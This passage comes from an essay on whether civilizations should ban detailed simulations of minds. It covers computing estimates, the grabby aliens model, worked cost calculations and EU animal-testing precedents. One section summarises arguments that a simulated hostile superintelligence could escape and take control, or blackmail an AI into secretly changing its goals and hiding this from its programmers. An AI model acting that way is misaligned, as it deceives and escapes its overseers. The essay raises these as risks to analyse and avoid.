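or a millionth of a second. If a ban stopped a civilization from running a thousand such histories, it would save a thousandth of a second on one of its computers. So the computing saved would be negligible, and growth-oriented parties would have no reason to welcome a ban as an economy. The low cost also means that even slightly useful information could justify a run. Each of those millionths of a second would contain every famine and war in history.

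Re-running evolution takes more computing because so many animals have lived. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked whether engineers could create human-level AI by imitating evolution. They started by counting neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total would be 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to include other animals. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. The low end looks too low, because the factors they list give at least 10^34.

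The table converts these figures into running times on Bostrom's planet-sized computer. The second row uses Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 calculations per second for a brain simulated down to its chemistry.

| What the computer simulates | Total operations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Human history, Bostrom's high estimate | 10^36 | A millionth of a second |
| Human history, with the chemistry of every brain | 1.5 × 10^45 | 25 minutes |
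| A billion years of evolution, low estimate | 3 × 10^38 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| The same, with very simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 5 minutes |
| The same, high estimate | 3 × 10^51 | 100 years |

At the high end, the computation needed to re-run evolution is no longer negligible. One run would occupy a planet-sized computer for a century, although a civilization with such a computer at every star in a galaxy could do billions of runs at once.

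The simulations could also need much more computing power than the table's estimates. Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems, not bodies, weather or landscapes. They judged that simulating everything down to the smallest physical details would be completely infeasible. Intelligence might also evolve very rarely. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, the simulators need about a million runs for each civilization, which would take one computer 100 million years at the high estimate. Shulman and Bostrom also consider an extreme case in which the odds per planet are one in 10^1000, so no civilization could find a second example by running evolution blindly.

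They expect engineers to find shortcuts that could cut the computing by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. For instance, an engineer could reward simulated creatures only for intelligence, without simulating their struggle against parasites. But many of these shortcuts would be unsuitable for studying aliens, because a civilization would want to know what nature usually produces, rather than find just any process that leads to intelligence. Parasites and famines, for example, may be part of the reason a species turns out suspicious or cooperative.

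### The grabby aliens model

Estimating how common civilizations are and when they will meet may not require simulating anyone. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models what it calls grabby civilizations. These expand at the same speed in every direction, visibly change the regions they control, prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

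The model has three parameters. The first, n, describes how the chance of a civilization appearing grows with time. Hanson and colleagues assume that life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which usually takes much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance that a planet completes all n steps within time T is then proportional to T^n. If n is 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Medical researchers use the same formula for cancer, since a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

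Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. On a planet that completes all the steps, each hard step and the time left over at the end have the same expected length, however difficult each step is. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so each interval should last about 5.4 ÷ (n + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies that n is 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5. After considering several corrections, they use 6 as a middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

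The second parameter is how often grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that humanity might become grabby within about ten million years, and that our date is typical for the start of such a civilization. If the rate were much higher, others would probably have filled the universe before we arrived, and if it were much lower, most grabby civilizations would begin long after us. The estimate doesn't require humanity to expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to estimating a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without actually jumping.

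We can estimate the third parameter, the speed of expansion, from the fact that astronomers see no grabby civilizations. Suppose one begins a billion light years away. If it expands at a tenth of the speed of light, its light reaches us after a billion years but its frontier takes ten billion, so we have nine billion years to notice it. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) So an empty sky is unsurprising only if grabby civilizations expand very fast. An earlier model, in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), gives similar results. In that model, if humanity arrived at the average time, we should expect to see about 35 such civilizations at a tenth of the speed of light, 1.2 at three-tenths and 0.013 at nine-tenths.

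With these estimates, Hanson and colleagues conclude that:

- grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the volume of the universe;
- each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies;
- if we expand, we will meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also explains why we exist so early. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, and if advanced life requires several hard steps, most of it should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should arise after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain our early arrival by taking the empty space first, so that civilizations like ours could never appear later.

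A civilization could use the model to roughly plan its defences. It would also get some warning before meeting another civilization. If two grabby civilizations begin at the same time, a billion light years apart, and both expand at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the first light from each will reach the other's frontier about 29 million years before the frontiers meet. Observers there could then study their real neighbour, which would be better evidence than any number of simulated ones.

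This warning depends on the neighbour being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding civilizations are easy to see. It cites a survey that found no obvious cases of a civilization turning most of a galaxy's starlight into waste heat. That is evidence against conspicuous civilizations but not discreet ones, and if expansion is discreet, we can infer much less about its speed from our empty sky. Hanson and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, and predict that careful astronomers would then find long circular arcs in the sky where controlled regions end. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a different objection, that a universe in which most regions are full but ours is still empty is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption in cosmology that the universe looks roughly the same everywhere.

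### What Earth alone can reveal

Much of the uncertainty about how easily intelligence evolves comes from having only one example. However hard it is for intelligence to evolve, everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did. Our existence is therefore at most weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and philosophers disagree about whether it is evidence at all.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were a random sample of everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so you should be 100/101 sure of heads. Another view adds that you should favour possibilities in which more people exist.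 That makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at your room number. The two effects cancel, so the chances are even. Applied to evolution, the second view overwhelmingly favours the idea that intelligence evolves fairly easily, while on the first view the answer depends on other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which distantly related species separately evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants became intelligent separately too. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observers could exist on a planet without such animals, so these cases are better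 evidence than our own existence that evolution produces moderate intelligence easily.

The evidence from these animals is not conclusive. They all inherited neurons, which evolved only once on Earth and might have required extraordinary luck. The step from a crow's abilities to a human's might also be very hard. Re-running evolution could test directly how hard such steps are, even if the dispute about the coin remains unsettled, and this may be the best reason to do it.

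But a civilization could learn a lot from runs without minds. Nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old. If the Great Filter is the origin of life or of complex cells, researchers could find it by simulating chemistry and microbes, which even the wide form of the simulation ban would allow. The ban would matter only for steps after the first animals, and its effect on those would depend heavily on which animals count as sentient, since Shulman and Bostrom's estimate includes insects and tiny crustaceans as well as birds and mammals.

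### What aliens would value

The grabby aliens model assumes nothing about civilizations' values except that they tend to expand. In the model, civilizations stop expanding when they meet, so it can't predict whether they will trade, fight or ignore each other.

Evolutionary theory may narrow the possibilities. Any species that builds spacecraft probably has a long history of cooperating in groups and learning from others, and most of its members should have evolved to care about their own survival or that of their relatives. Tomasik attributes human empathy partly to parental instincts and trade, and notes that some of these causes would apply to any technological civilization. He still guesses that humans are more empathetic than average, partly because they seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth, and partly because people tend to prefer their own society's morals and so would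 find most alien morals worse, whatever they were.

Such arguments are about evolved creatures, but the neighbours a civilization meets are likely to be AIs. If their makers controlled them well, the AIs may share their makers' values; otherwise, they may value almost anything. Predicting an AI's goals would require simulating its design and training in detail, and small accidents might decide the result. A civilization could learn a lot about the range of outcomes from such simulations, but not which outcome its real neighbour had experienced.

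An AI's final goals may not matter for some of its decisions. *Our Reality* lists reasons it might be wrong, including the possibility that game theory makes all superintelligences predictable to each other. An AI whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is happy people both need matter and energy, which a war would waste. Each might therefore arm itself, avoid attacking a stronger neighbour and agree on a border.

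This argument works only if each AI would accept a share of what it wants. Some AIs would rather gamble on getting everything, like the agent in Tomasik's example whose payoff is the square of the matter it controls. Others might want to destroy what their neighbours care about. Game theorists can calculate what an agent with given goals should do, but not how common those goals are. A civilization could prepare for the whole range of goals by keeping strong defences and offering trade. Knowing others' values would be most useful for cooperating without contact, where neither side can observe or question the other, but there a civilization would never find out whether its simulations had been right.

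### Simulating a hostile superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that an AI studying distant civilizations in detail might build a model of a hostile superintelligence inside itself. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes several ways this could go wrong. The simulated superintelligence might escape and take control. The AI might be open to blackmail if it concluded that the superintelligence would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals and hid the change from its programmers. It might also commit mindcrime by simulating the aliens who built the superintelligence.

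The entry also describes a stranger risk, which Yudkowsky explains further in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of an AI like ours. If our AI can't tell whether it is one of these copies, it may decide that it probably is, and that the superintelligence has chosen its real environment. An AI built to obey its programmers might then conclude that its real programmer is the superintelligence.

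Arbital recommends designing the first advanced AIs not to think about aliens at all, since no known task requires it. A critic in the discussion below the entry found the worry unconvincing, arguing that an AI with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think safely, and that developers would have to make it a good judge of its own weaknesses anyway. The reply was that the danger lies in an AI whose goals make it use only a fraction of its abilities, because it could contain something smaller that has no such restraint.

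The risk of escape depends heavily on how detailed the simulation is. Nothing could escape from a model that records a 10% chance of a hostile neighbour, or from the grabby aliens model. Stopping a run before anyone in it builds a superintelligence would also avoid the problem, if the simulators could reliably tell when that was about to happen. Growth-oriented parties therefore have a selfish reason to prefer coarse models, at least until they trust their own security. This reason would be weaker for a civilization with millions of years of experience containing dangerous programs, and the entry makes an exception for an AI known to be extremely robust.

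Coarse models give less protection against the other dangers. An AI can be misled about its environment merely by believing that somebody is running many copies of it. It could reach that belief through abstract reasoning, without simulating anyone, and the distant superintelligence might not have to run any copies. Developers would have to fix this weakness in how the AI reasons about its situation, whether or not they accepted a simulation ban.

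### The risk of being shut down

Greene argues that a civilization could endanger itself by simulating its ancestors. If civilizations like ours run many such simulations, most people with experiences like ours live inside one. A civilization about to switch on its own simulations therefore has strong evidence that it is simulated. If it is, its simulations would run inside somebody else's, and the outermost computer would have to do all the computing.

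That computer might run out of capacity, and programmers today usually respond to such a problem by terminating the program. The simulators could instead alter the simulated world, for example by making its computers fail. But if they were doing historical research, changing the world's physics or psychology would defeat the purpose of the simulation. Greene therefore thinks termination is a serious possibility, though only one among many.

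In Greene's example, a computer scientist named Margaret can run millions of simulations of her own past. Her program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. If Margaret decides to run it, she should expect the other Margarets to decide the same, so she is almost certainly a simulation about to be terminated. If she decides not to, the original Margaret presumably made the same choice, so no simulations exist and she could have run the program safely. Leaning towards either choice therefore gives her a reason to reconsider it.

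Causal decision theorists would object that Margaret's choice can't affect whether she is simulated, though if she is simulated, her choice would still kill her. The argument also depends on minds being possible in computers and on simulators having aims and programming habits like ours. Nobody has evidence about those aims or habits.

Even if all this is true, the concern about computing capacity applies to far more than simulated minds. Bostrom notes that simulators would have to represent a computer inside a simulation down to its individual logic elements. By his figures, a planet-sized computer performs as many operations in one second as a million simulations of human history would need. Simulators short of capacity would have reason to stop a civilization that filled the galaxy with such computers, even if it used them only to forecast the weather. Banning simulations of minds would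 do little to reduce this risk, and expansionists who took the risk seriously would have to reconsider expansion itself.

Only the other half of Greene's argument, that deciding to simulate is evidence of being simulated, gives a special reason to avoid detailed mind simulations. Nobody could live inside a coarse model without experiences, so a civilization that used only such models would not add to this evidence. But other guesses about the simulators have different implications. If *Our Reality* is right that the simulators want to see which AI we build, they might end our world as soon as we build it, or as soon as we make sure that we never will.

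## What a ban would cost

A civilization that gave up detailed simulations of its neighbours would still have to decide whether to arm against them. It would have to rely on coarser models or guess, and it would sometimes choose badly when a simulation could have warned it. The cost of a ban is how much worse off this leaves it:

cost of the ban = value of the best plan using any method − value of the best plan that follows the ban

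Each plan's value is what remains after subtracting the resources used for computing, so the formula already includes any computing the ban saves. A civilization with no rivals can't gain from a ban, because it could already choose not to run simulations. But if two rival civilizations each use 1% of their resources to simulate the other and their advantages cancel out, a ban that binds both leaves each of them 1% better off.

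### A ceiling on the cost of lost information

No simulation, however detailed, can lead to better choices than knowing the truth would. A civilization that loses all its sources of information can still make whichever choice is best on average. So if a ban only removes information, the loss can't exceed the difference between how well the civilization would do knowing the truth and how well it would do with no information. Decision theorists call this difference the value of perfect information.

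The calculation requires a complete list of the available choices, but a simulation might reveal an option that nobody had thought of, such as a defence that needs fewer resources. The ceiling would then be higher than it seemed. The ceiling also excludes anything besides information that a ban would take away, such as digital workers or citizens.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A civilization has one neighbour, which has a 10% chance of being hostile. If the civilization is unarmed, it will lose 30% of its resources to a hostile neighbour. Arming uses 2% of its resources and protects it completely.

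1. With no information, staying unarmed has an expected loss of 10% × 30% = 3%. Arming loses 2%, so the civilization arms.
2. If it knew the truth, it would arm only against a hostile neighbour, for an expected loss of 10% × 2% = 0.2%. Perfect information is therefore worth 2% − 0.2% = 1.8%.
3. A coarse model is right 90% of the time, whether the neighbour is hostile or peaceful. A detailed simulation is right 99% of the time. In either case, the civilization arms only if the prediction is "hostile".

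The table multiplies the chance of each outcome by the resources lost.

| Neighbour | Prediction | Loss | Coarse model | Detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 2% | 9% × 2% = 0.18% | 9.9% × 2% = 0.198% |
| Hostile | Peaceful | 30% | 1% × 30% = 0.30% | 0.1% × 30% = 0.03% |
| Peaceful | Hostile | 2% | 9% × 2% = 0.18% | 0.9% × 2% = 0.018% |
| Peaceful | Peaceful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
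| Total | | | 0.66% | about 0.25% |

A ban on the detailed simulation would lose the civilization 0.66% − 0.25%, or about 0.41%, of its resources, minus the computing saved. If the simulation would have used 0.1% of those resources, the net loss is 0.31%. If it would have used more than 0.41%, the civilization would not have run it anyway, so the ban loses nothing. The computing saved would often be negligible, since even simulating all of human history might take a planet-sized computer less than an hour.

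The coarse model provides most of the benefit. It cuts the expected loss by 1.34 percentage points, and the detailed simulation cuts it by another 0.41.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the coarse model is. If it is right 95% of the time, the expected loss under the ban is 0.43%, 0.18 percentage points of which come from the ban. If it is right 80% of the time, the expected loss is 1.12%, with 0.87 points from the ban. Below about 61%, the civilization would do better to ignore the model and always arm, and the ban would add about 1.75 points to the expected loss.

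Expected loss is a better measure of the coarse model than overall accuracy, because missing a hostile neighbour does 15 times as much damage as a false alarm. Suppose its designers made it more cautious, so that it caught 98% of hostile neighbours but wrongly flagged 20% of peaceful ones. It would be right only 82% of the time, but the expected loss would fall from 0.66% to 0.62%.

A ban also does less harm because the civilization could always protect itself by giving up 2%. Information could therefore never be worth more than 2%, even if a hostile neighbour would take everything. Information would also be worthless if no defence worked, since the civilization would do the same thing whatever it learned. A ban does much more harm when mistakes are disastrous and precautions are effective but require large sacrifices. For example, there might be a 20% chance of a hostile neighbour, and a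 civilization might lose everything if unarmed but give up 20% to arm. The same two models would then give expected losses of 7.2% and 4.3%, so the ban would raise the expected loss by about 2.9 percentage points.

Tomasik thinks the terms of a compromise between expansionists and those who want a ban should depend on how likely each side would be to win if they fought. If expansionists would lose everything in a defeat, then accepting a ban that makes them lose 0.41% is better than fighting whenever the other side has more than a 0.41% chance of winning, even before counting the damage done by the fight. Tomasik also warns his own side against settling too early for too little, because its support may grow. He compares the decision to a startup's choice of when to sell, since a startup can sell too early or too late. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less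 than that by 2012.

### What grows with territory

For a civilization with a billion stars, 0.41% is about four million. Whether the percentage stays the same as the civilization expands depends on what the simulations are for.

A new medicine only has to be discovered once, so any extra resources needed to discover it under a ban are a smaller share of a larger civilization's total. If the slower research uses an extra year of one star's output, that is a thousandth of the year's output for a civilization with a thousand stars and a billionth for one with a billion.

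Sending the results to every star might take a long time. Tomasik notes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light years across, so a message from its centre would take 55 million years to reach the edge. Distant regions that couldn't wait would have to repeat the research or do without the results. Within the Milky Way, messages would arrive in at most about 100,000 years.

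What a civilization learns about one rival may not apply to the next, so its need for simulations could grow with the number of rivals. If it occupies a sphere, doubling the radius gives it eight times as many stars but only four times as much frontier. If neighbours are spread evenly along the frontier, it would then have half as many neighbours per star. But the neighbours may be expanding too, and a stronger neighbour can take more. In the worked example, the loss from a ban would remain a fixed share of the civilization's resources if the neighbour always grew strong enough to take 30% of them.

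A civilization may also create its own rivals. Tomasik doubts that AIs could keep exactly the same goals for billions of years, and expects the beliefs and values of galaxies that can't communicate to diverge. A civilization might then have to predict how the descendants of its colonists would behave, though it would have records of what the colonists were like when they left.

### The cost of delay

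Complying with a ban could also take time. For example, engineers might have to design space probes that work without any component that suffers. Some people with growth-oriented values see even a short delay as an enormous loss.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by not having colonized the Virgo Supercluster. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second. That would be enough to run 10^38 minds at a time. If each lives for a century, the loss is 10^38 lives per century, or roughly 10^29 per second. Even if all the inhabitants were biological, with 10^10 around each star, the loss would be more than 10^13 lives per second.

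These numbers are enormous because the future as a whole is enormous. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a century's delay loses 0.00001% of the total. A delay would have to last about four million years to lose as much as the 0.41% in the worked example.

Bostrom similarly argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about whether colonization happens than about when. In his view, reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although he meant the loss from delay. The difference matters here because a ban could affect both when expansion happens and how well it goes. If a ban prevented research that would have reduced the risk of extinction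 by even a hundredth of a percentage point, that would matter more than a century's delay. But a ban could be worth a very long delay if it stopped an AI from accidentally releasing a hostile superintelligence it had simulated.

Bostrom's estimate is also open to the moral objection that it counts people who will never exist as a loss. He accepts that someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway need not agree. Such a person may still want faster progress, because people alive today could die of old age before better medicine arrives. A ban that delayed medical research by ten years could matter more to them than one that delayed colonization by a thousand years.

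Sotala and Gloor describe other views on which the lost lives matter less. Some people think it is more important to help those who exist than to create new happy people, and some think no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Bostrom also assumes the new lives would be worth living, but Sotala and Gloor point out that he later discussed ways technology and competition could eliminate everything worth caring about.

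In their example, an AI that took the estimate literally and wanted to maximize happiness might build its colonizing robots with components that suffer, if that design was the easiest and a better one would take longer to develop. The AI would dislike the suffering but regard every second of delay as worse. By the calculation above, however, it would lose only a millionth of a billion-year future even if it spent a thousand years designing better robots, so it could agree to a ban while giving up very little.

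That reasoning assumes nobody else takes the stars in the meantime. A distant neighbour would gain little from a short delay. If both civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light, one that starts a century late will lose only about 50 light years of territory in the neighbour's direction. But a rival on the same planet could use the delay to take all the territory. Saad imagines a world in which some places ban digital workers for ethical reasons or to protect human jobs. Investment moves to places without such laws, opposition fades, and digital workers take over nearly everywhere. A group that adopted a ban alone would therefore lose far more than it would under a ban that applied to everyone.

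### Narrow, middle and wide bans

If everyone could identify the forbidden programs perfectly, widening the ban could only leave growth-oriented parties worse off, because each wider form forbids everything the narrower one does and more. The table extends the worked example with invented accuracies for the best model that each form of the ban allows.

| Form of ban | Best permitted model | Accuracy | Cost of lost information |
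|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A simulation of contented minds | 97% | 0.09% |
| Middle | A detailed simulation without experiences | 95% | 0.18% |
| Wide | A coarse-grained model | 90% | 0.41% |

In practice, the order could be different. Under the middle form, a cautious test for sentience might rule out some coarse models that the wide form allows. If the best model that passed were right only 85% of the time, the loss would be 0.64%, more than under the wide form. The narrow form could have a similar problem if inspectors could not reliably tell contented minds from suffering ones.

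The middle and wide forms could also take away far more than information. They would forbid simulated people, who make up all of Bostrom's higher estimate of 10^29 lives per second. Biological people would still be allowed, but there would be only about one for every 10^16 simulated people in that estimate. Anyone who wants to fill space with happy digital minds would lose nearly all their reason to expand, though a paperclip maximizer would not. Exempting minds created for their own sake would solve most of this problem but create a loophole, since a historian could claim that the inhabitants of a simulated 1914 were created for their own sake.

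The narrow form avoids that loss, but it could restrict how digital people work. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to be mostly happy. If he is wrong and suffering workers produce 1% more, the narrow form would reduce digital workers' output by about 1% for as long as they worked. This loss would grow with the economy, and the value of perfect information does not limit it.

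Saad suggests that researchers could replace some animal experiments with simulated animals that are unconscious or have only good experiences. The narrow form of the ban would permit both kinds, while the middle form would permit only the unconscious ones. A ban could increase the suffering of real animals if scientists who couldn't simulate an animal experimented on a real one instead.

### The European cosmetics ban

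Laws on animal testing are the closest precedent for a simulation ban, because they also give up information to prevent suffering. The European Union (EU) passed its first ban on selling animal-tested cosmetic ingredients in 1993, to take effect in 1998, but postponed it three times because alternatives weren't ready. It later brought in a stricter law in stages:

- **2004:** a ban on testing finished cosmetics on animals within the EU.
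- **March 2009:** a ban on testing ingredients within the EU, and on selling cosmetics tested on animals anywhere to meet EU cosmetics rules. The sales ban made exceptions for tests of a few complicated health effects, such as cancer and harm to reproduction.
- **March 2013:** an end to those exceptions.

The last stage took effect even though scientists still had no full replacement for the remaining tests. According to the European Commission's *The animal testing and marketing ban* (2013), legislators had chosen to end animal testing for cosmetics whether or not alternatives existed. Consumers would remain safe because companies couldn't sell a product they hadn't shown to be safe.

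The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions* (2013) reports industry forecasts that large companies would lose 3–20% in turnover and profitability by 2015 and 1–25% after 2018, and that up to 8,000 research staff could lose their jobs. Companies that had already stopped relying on new animal tests thought the economic effects could be positive.

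Early reports showed little sign of such damage. In the European Commission's *The development, validation and legal acceptance of methods alternative to animal testing* (2016), most member states reported no case of a company being unable to sell a product for lack of an alternative test. One state passed on such complaints from industry, though it wasn't always clear that the ban was the cause. Only nine states gave a view on innovation. Four saw no harm and five saw possible harm, but these views were not always based on data.

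Later figures don't settle the question either. The European Commission's *Assessment of the cumulative impact of recent EU product legislation* (2025) puts the industry's 2023 turnover at €96 billion, so the ban clearly didn't destroy the industry. But nobody knows what turnover would have been without the ban, and a loss of a few per cent would be easy to miss.

The law may have encouraged scientists to develop alternatives. The European Commission counted six newly validated methods from 1998 to 2002 and 13 from 2003 to 2009, a rise from 1.2 to about 1.9 a year. Other advances in biology could explain part of the rise, and public money also helped. The EU's main research programme put more than €250 million into alternatives from 2007 to 2013. A simulation ban might similarly speed up the development of coarse models, which would make the ban less of a burden over time, but the resources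 spent developing them would count against it.

The precedent is less encouraging about enforcement. Inspectors mainly checked the files that companies must keep on each product, which were often incomplete. Some contained little more than a statement that nobody had tested the final product on animals. States reported only one violation, by an importer, which could mean that companies obeyed the law or that inspectors rarely looked hard enough.

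REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, also weakened the ban. It can require animal tests to protect workers or the environment, even for ingredients used only in cosmetics. Citeline's *EU REACH Analysis Corroborates Animal Welfare View* reports that animal tests on cosmetic ingredients fell dramatically after March 2013 but did not stop. The chemicals company Symrise challenged orders to test two sunscreen ingredients on animals and lost. After the decision, the campaign group PETA called the ban worthless, according to Citeline's *EU High Court Is ‘Indifferent To Modern Values’*. In *We call for strengthening of Cosmetic Products Regulation*, Cruelty Free International continues to demand that the ban take precedence over REACH.

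A simulation ban could conflict with other rules. Saad imagines governments requiring companies to test new AI agents in virtual worlds so extensively that the agents under test come to outnumber humans. If those agents were sentient, safety law would require simulations that the middle form of the ban forbids.

### Exceptions for clear need

Tomasik describes a less strict arrangement, in which an ethics committee would allow a painful method of training robots only if a company showed a clear need for it. He compares this to current disputes over animal testing, and thinks a similar compromise could cover psychological experiments on conscious artificial minds.

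Exceptions would work well if a few simulations provide most of the value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers want to run 1,000 simulations worth 0.41% of resources in total, and that ten of them provide nine-tenths of that value. If a committee approved only those ten, the loss from the ban would fall to about 0.04% of resources, and the ban would still prevent 99% of the simulations.

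The committee would have to identify the right ten without running them, and applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate. It could ask each applicant what decision the simulation would affect, what they would do without it, and what result would change their mind, then use the answers to calculate the most the simulation could be worth. In the worked example, even perfect information would be worth only 0.46% more than the coarse model. The committee could reject many applications because this maximum was too low, without deciding whether the simulated minds would be conscious.

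The European Commission considered a similar system for cosmetics, which would have allowed animal tests for innovative ingredients with significant benefits for consumers or the environment. Officials expected to approve 10–15 exceptions a year, each using about 100 animals, for a total of 1,000–1,500. Tests done outside the EU for products sold on the EU market then used 15,000–27,000 animals a year. Each application would have cost a company about €15,000, and the system would have needed only two full-time officials.

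The paperwork would therefore have been cheap, and the system would have spared at least 90% of the animals if those estimates were right. The European Commission still rejected it. It thought the system would mainly help large companies that could afford to gather the evidence, and that officials would have no objective way to decide which benefits were significant. It also feared that any change to the ban would weaken the effort to find alternatives.

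The same objections apply to simulations, although their benefits might be far greater than those of a new sunscreen. Some opponents may also refuse on principle to weigh suffering against profit. Tomasik cites evidence that people become less willing to compromise on something sacred when they are offered money, but can become more willing when they are offered something else they hold sacred. People with suffering-focused values might be more willing to accept an exception for research that could prevent a war than an exception that would save computing power.

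### American and British moves to replace animal tests

American regulators have recently tried to make alternatives to animal tests easier to use without banning the tests. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published a plan to reduce animal testing of new drugs. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces references to "animal studies" in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical studies", which makes clear that companies can also submit evidence from human cells or computer models (FDA, 2026). The rule doesn't prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The agency also published 25 examples of how companies had used such alternatives.

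The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes draft guidance from March 2026 on how the agency will judge alternatives. Developers must say which decision a method is meant to support, and the agency then considers whether it is good enough for that decision. The agency also notes that animal studies may still be important when a drug harms the body through interactions between several organs.

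The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a more ambitious goal of ending its use of tests on mammals by 2035. According to National Law Review's *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments* (2026), the EPA accepted 13 more alternative methods in June 2026.

One recent substitute is simple enough to work out by hand. To predict how poisonous a mixture is when swallowed, the EPA will use this formula for some pesticides:

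100/T = c₁/t₁ + c₂/t₂ + …

Here t₁ is the estimated lethal dose of the first toxic ingredient, c₁ is its percentage of the mixture, and T is the lethal dose of the whole mixture. Suppose 10% of a product is a substance with a lethal dose of 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the rest is harmless. Then 100/T = 10/500, so T is 5,000 milligrams per kilogram. Mondaq's *EPA Announces Two Scientific Advances Designed To Modernize Safety Reviews* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of nearly 700 pesticide products, the formula reliably identified those with very low toxicity. The formula can therefore spare animals from tests of fairly harmless products, even if it is less reliable for dangerous ones.

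In November 2025 the British government published its own strategy for replacing animals in science. It aimed to end required animal tests for skin and eye irritation and skin allergies in 2026, and to cut some drug tests on dogs and monkeys by 2030. Like the American agencies, it started with tests for which scientists already had good alternatives.

It is too early to know how far either country will get. According to a paper described in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, the American plan has produced early results, but it will probably be hard to use alternatives on a large scale and to get regulators in different countries to accept the same ones.

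### Where the comparison fails

Regulators use animal tests to estimate how a chemical affects people, so a model made from human cells can be more accurate than the test it replaces. A coarse model of a mind cannot be more accurate than a perfectly faithful simulation of the same mind, though it could outperform a bad simulation or give an equally useful answer with less computing.

Cosmetics companies also had a large stock of data from animal tests done before the deadlines, which the EU let them keep using. The member states that saw no harm to innovation gave the amount of existing data as their main reason. A civilization that banned detailed simulations before running any would have no such data, and it might find good substitutes much harder to build if they have to learn from detailed simulations. Allowing some simulations before the ban took effect would help, but people with suffering-focused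 values might think this gave expansionists a reason to run as many as they could before the deadline.

The stakes also differ from those of the EU's cosmetics ban, because a company can leave out an ingredient it can't prove safe, but a civilization can't avoid having neighbours. Other EU laws allow animal tests for medicines and chemicals when no alternative exists, and require scientists to replace or reduce them where they can. These laws are a better precedent for simulations used in medicine or defence, and they are closer to Tomasik's ethics committee than to a complete ban.

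Europe could also enforce its ban abroad because companies elsewhere wanted to sell to Europeans. Nobody could put similar pressure on a galaxy that needed nothing from the others. Tomasik proposes settling each galaxy with people from both camps, so that neither has to rely on distant inspectors. He still worries that one side might eliminate the other, and that the rest of the civilization might be unable to find out or respond.
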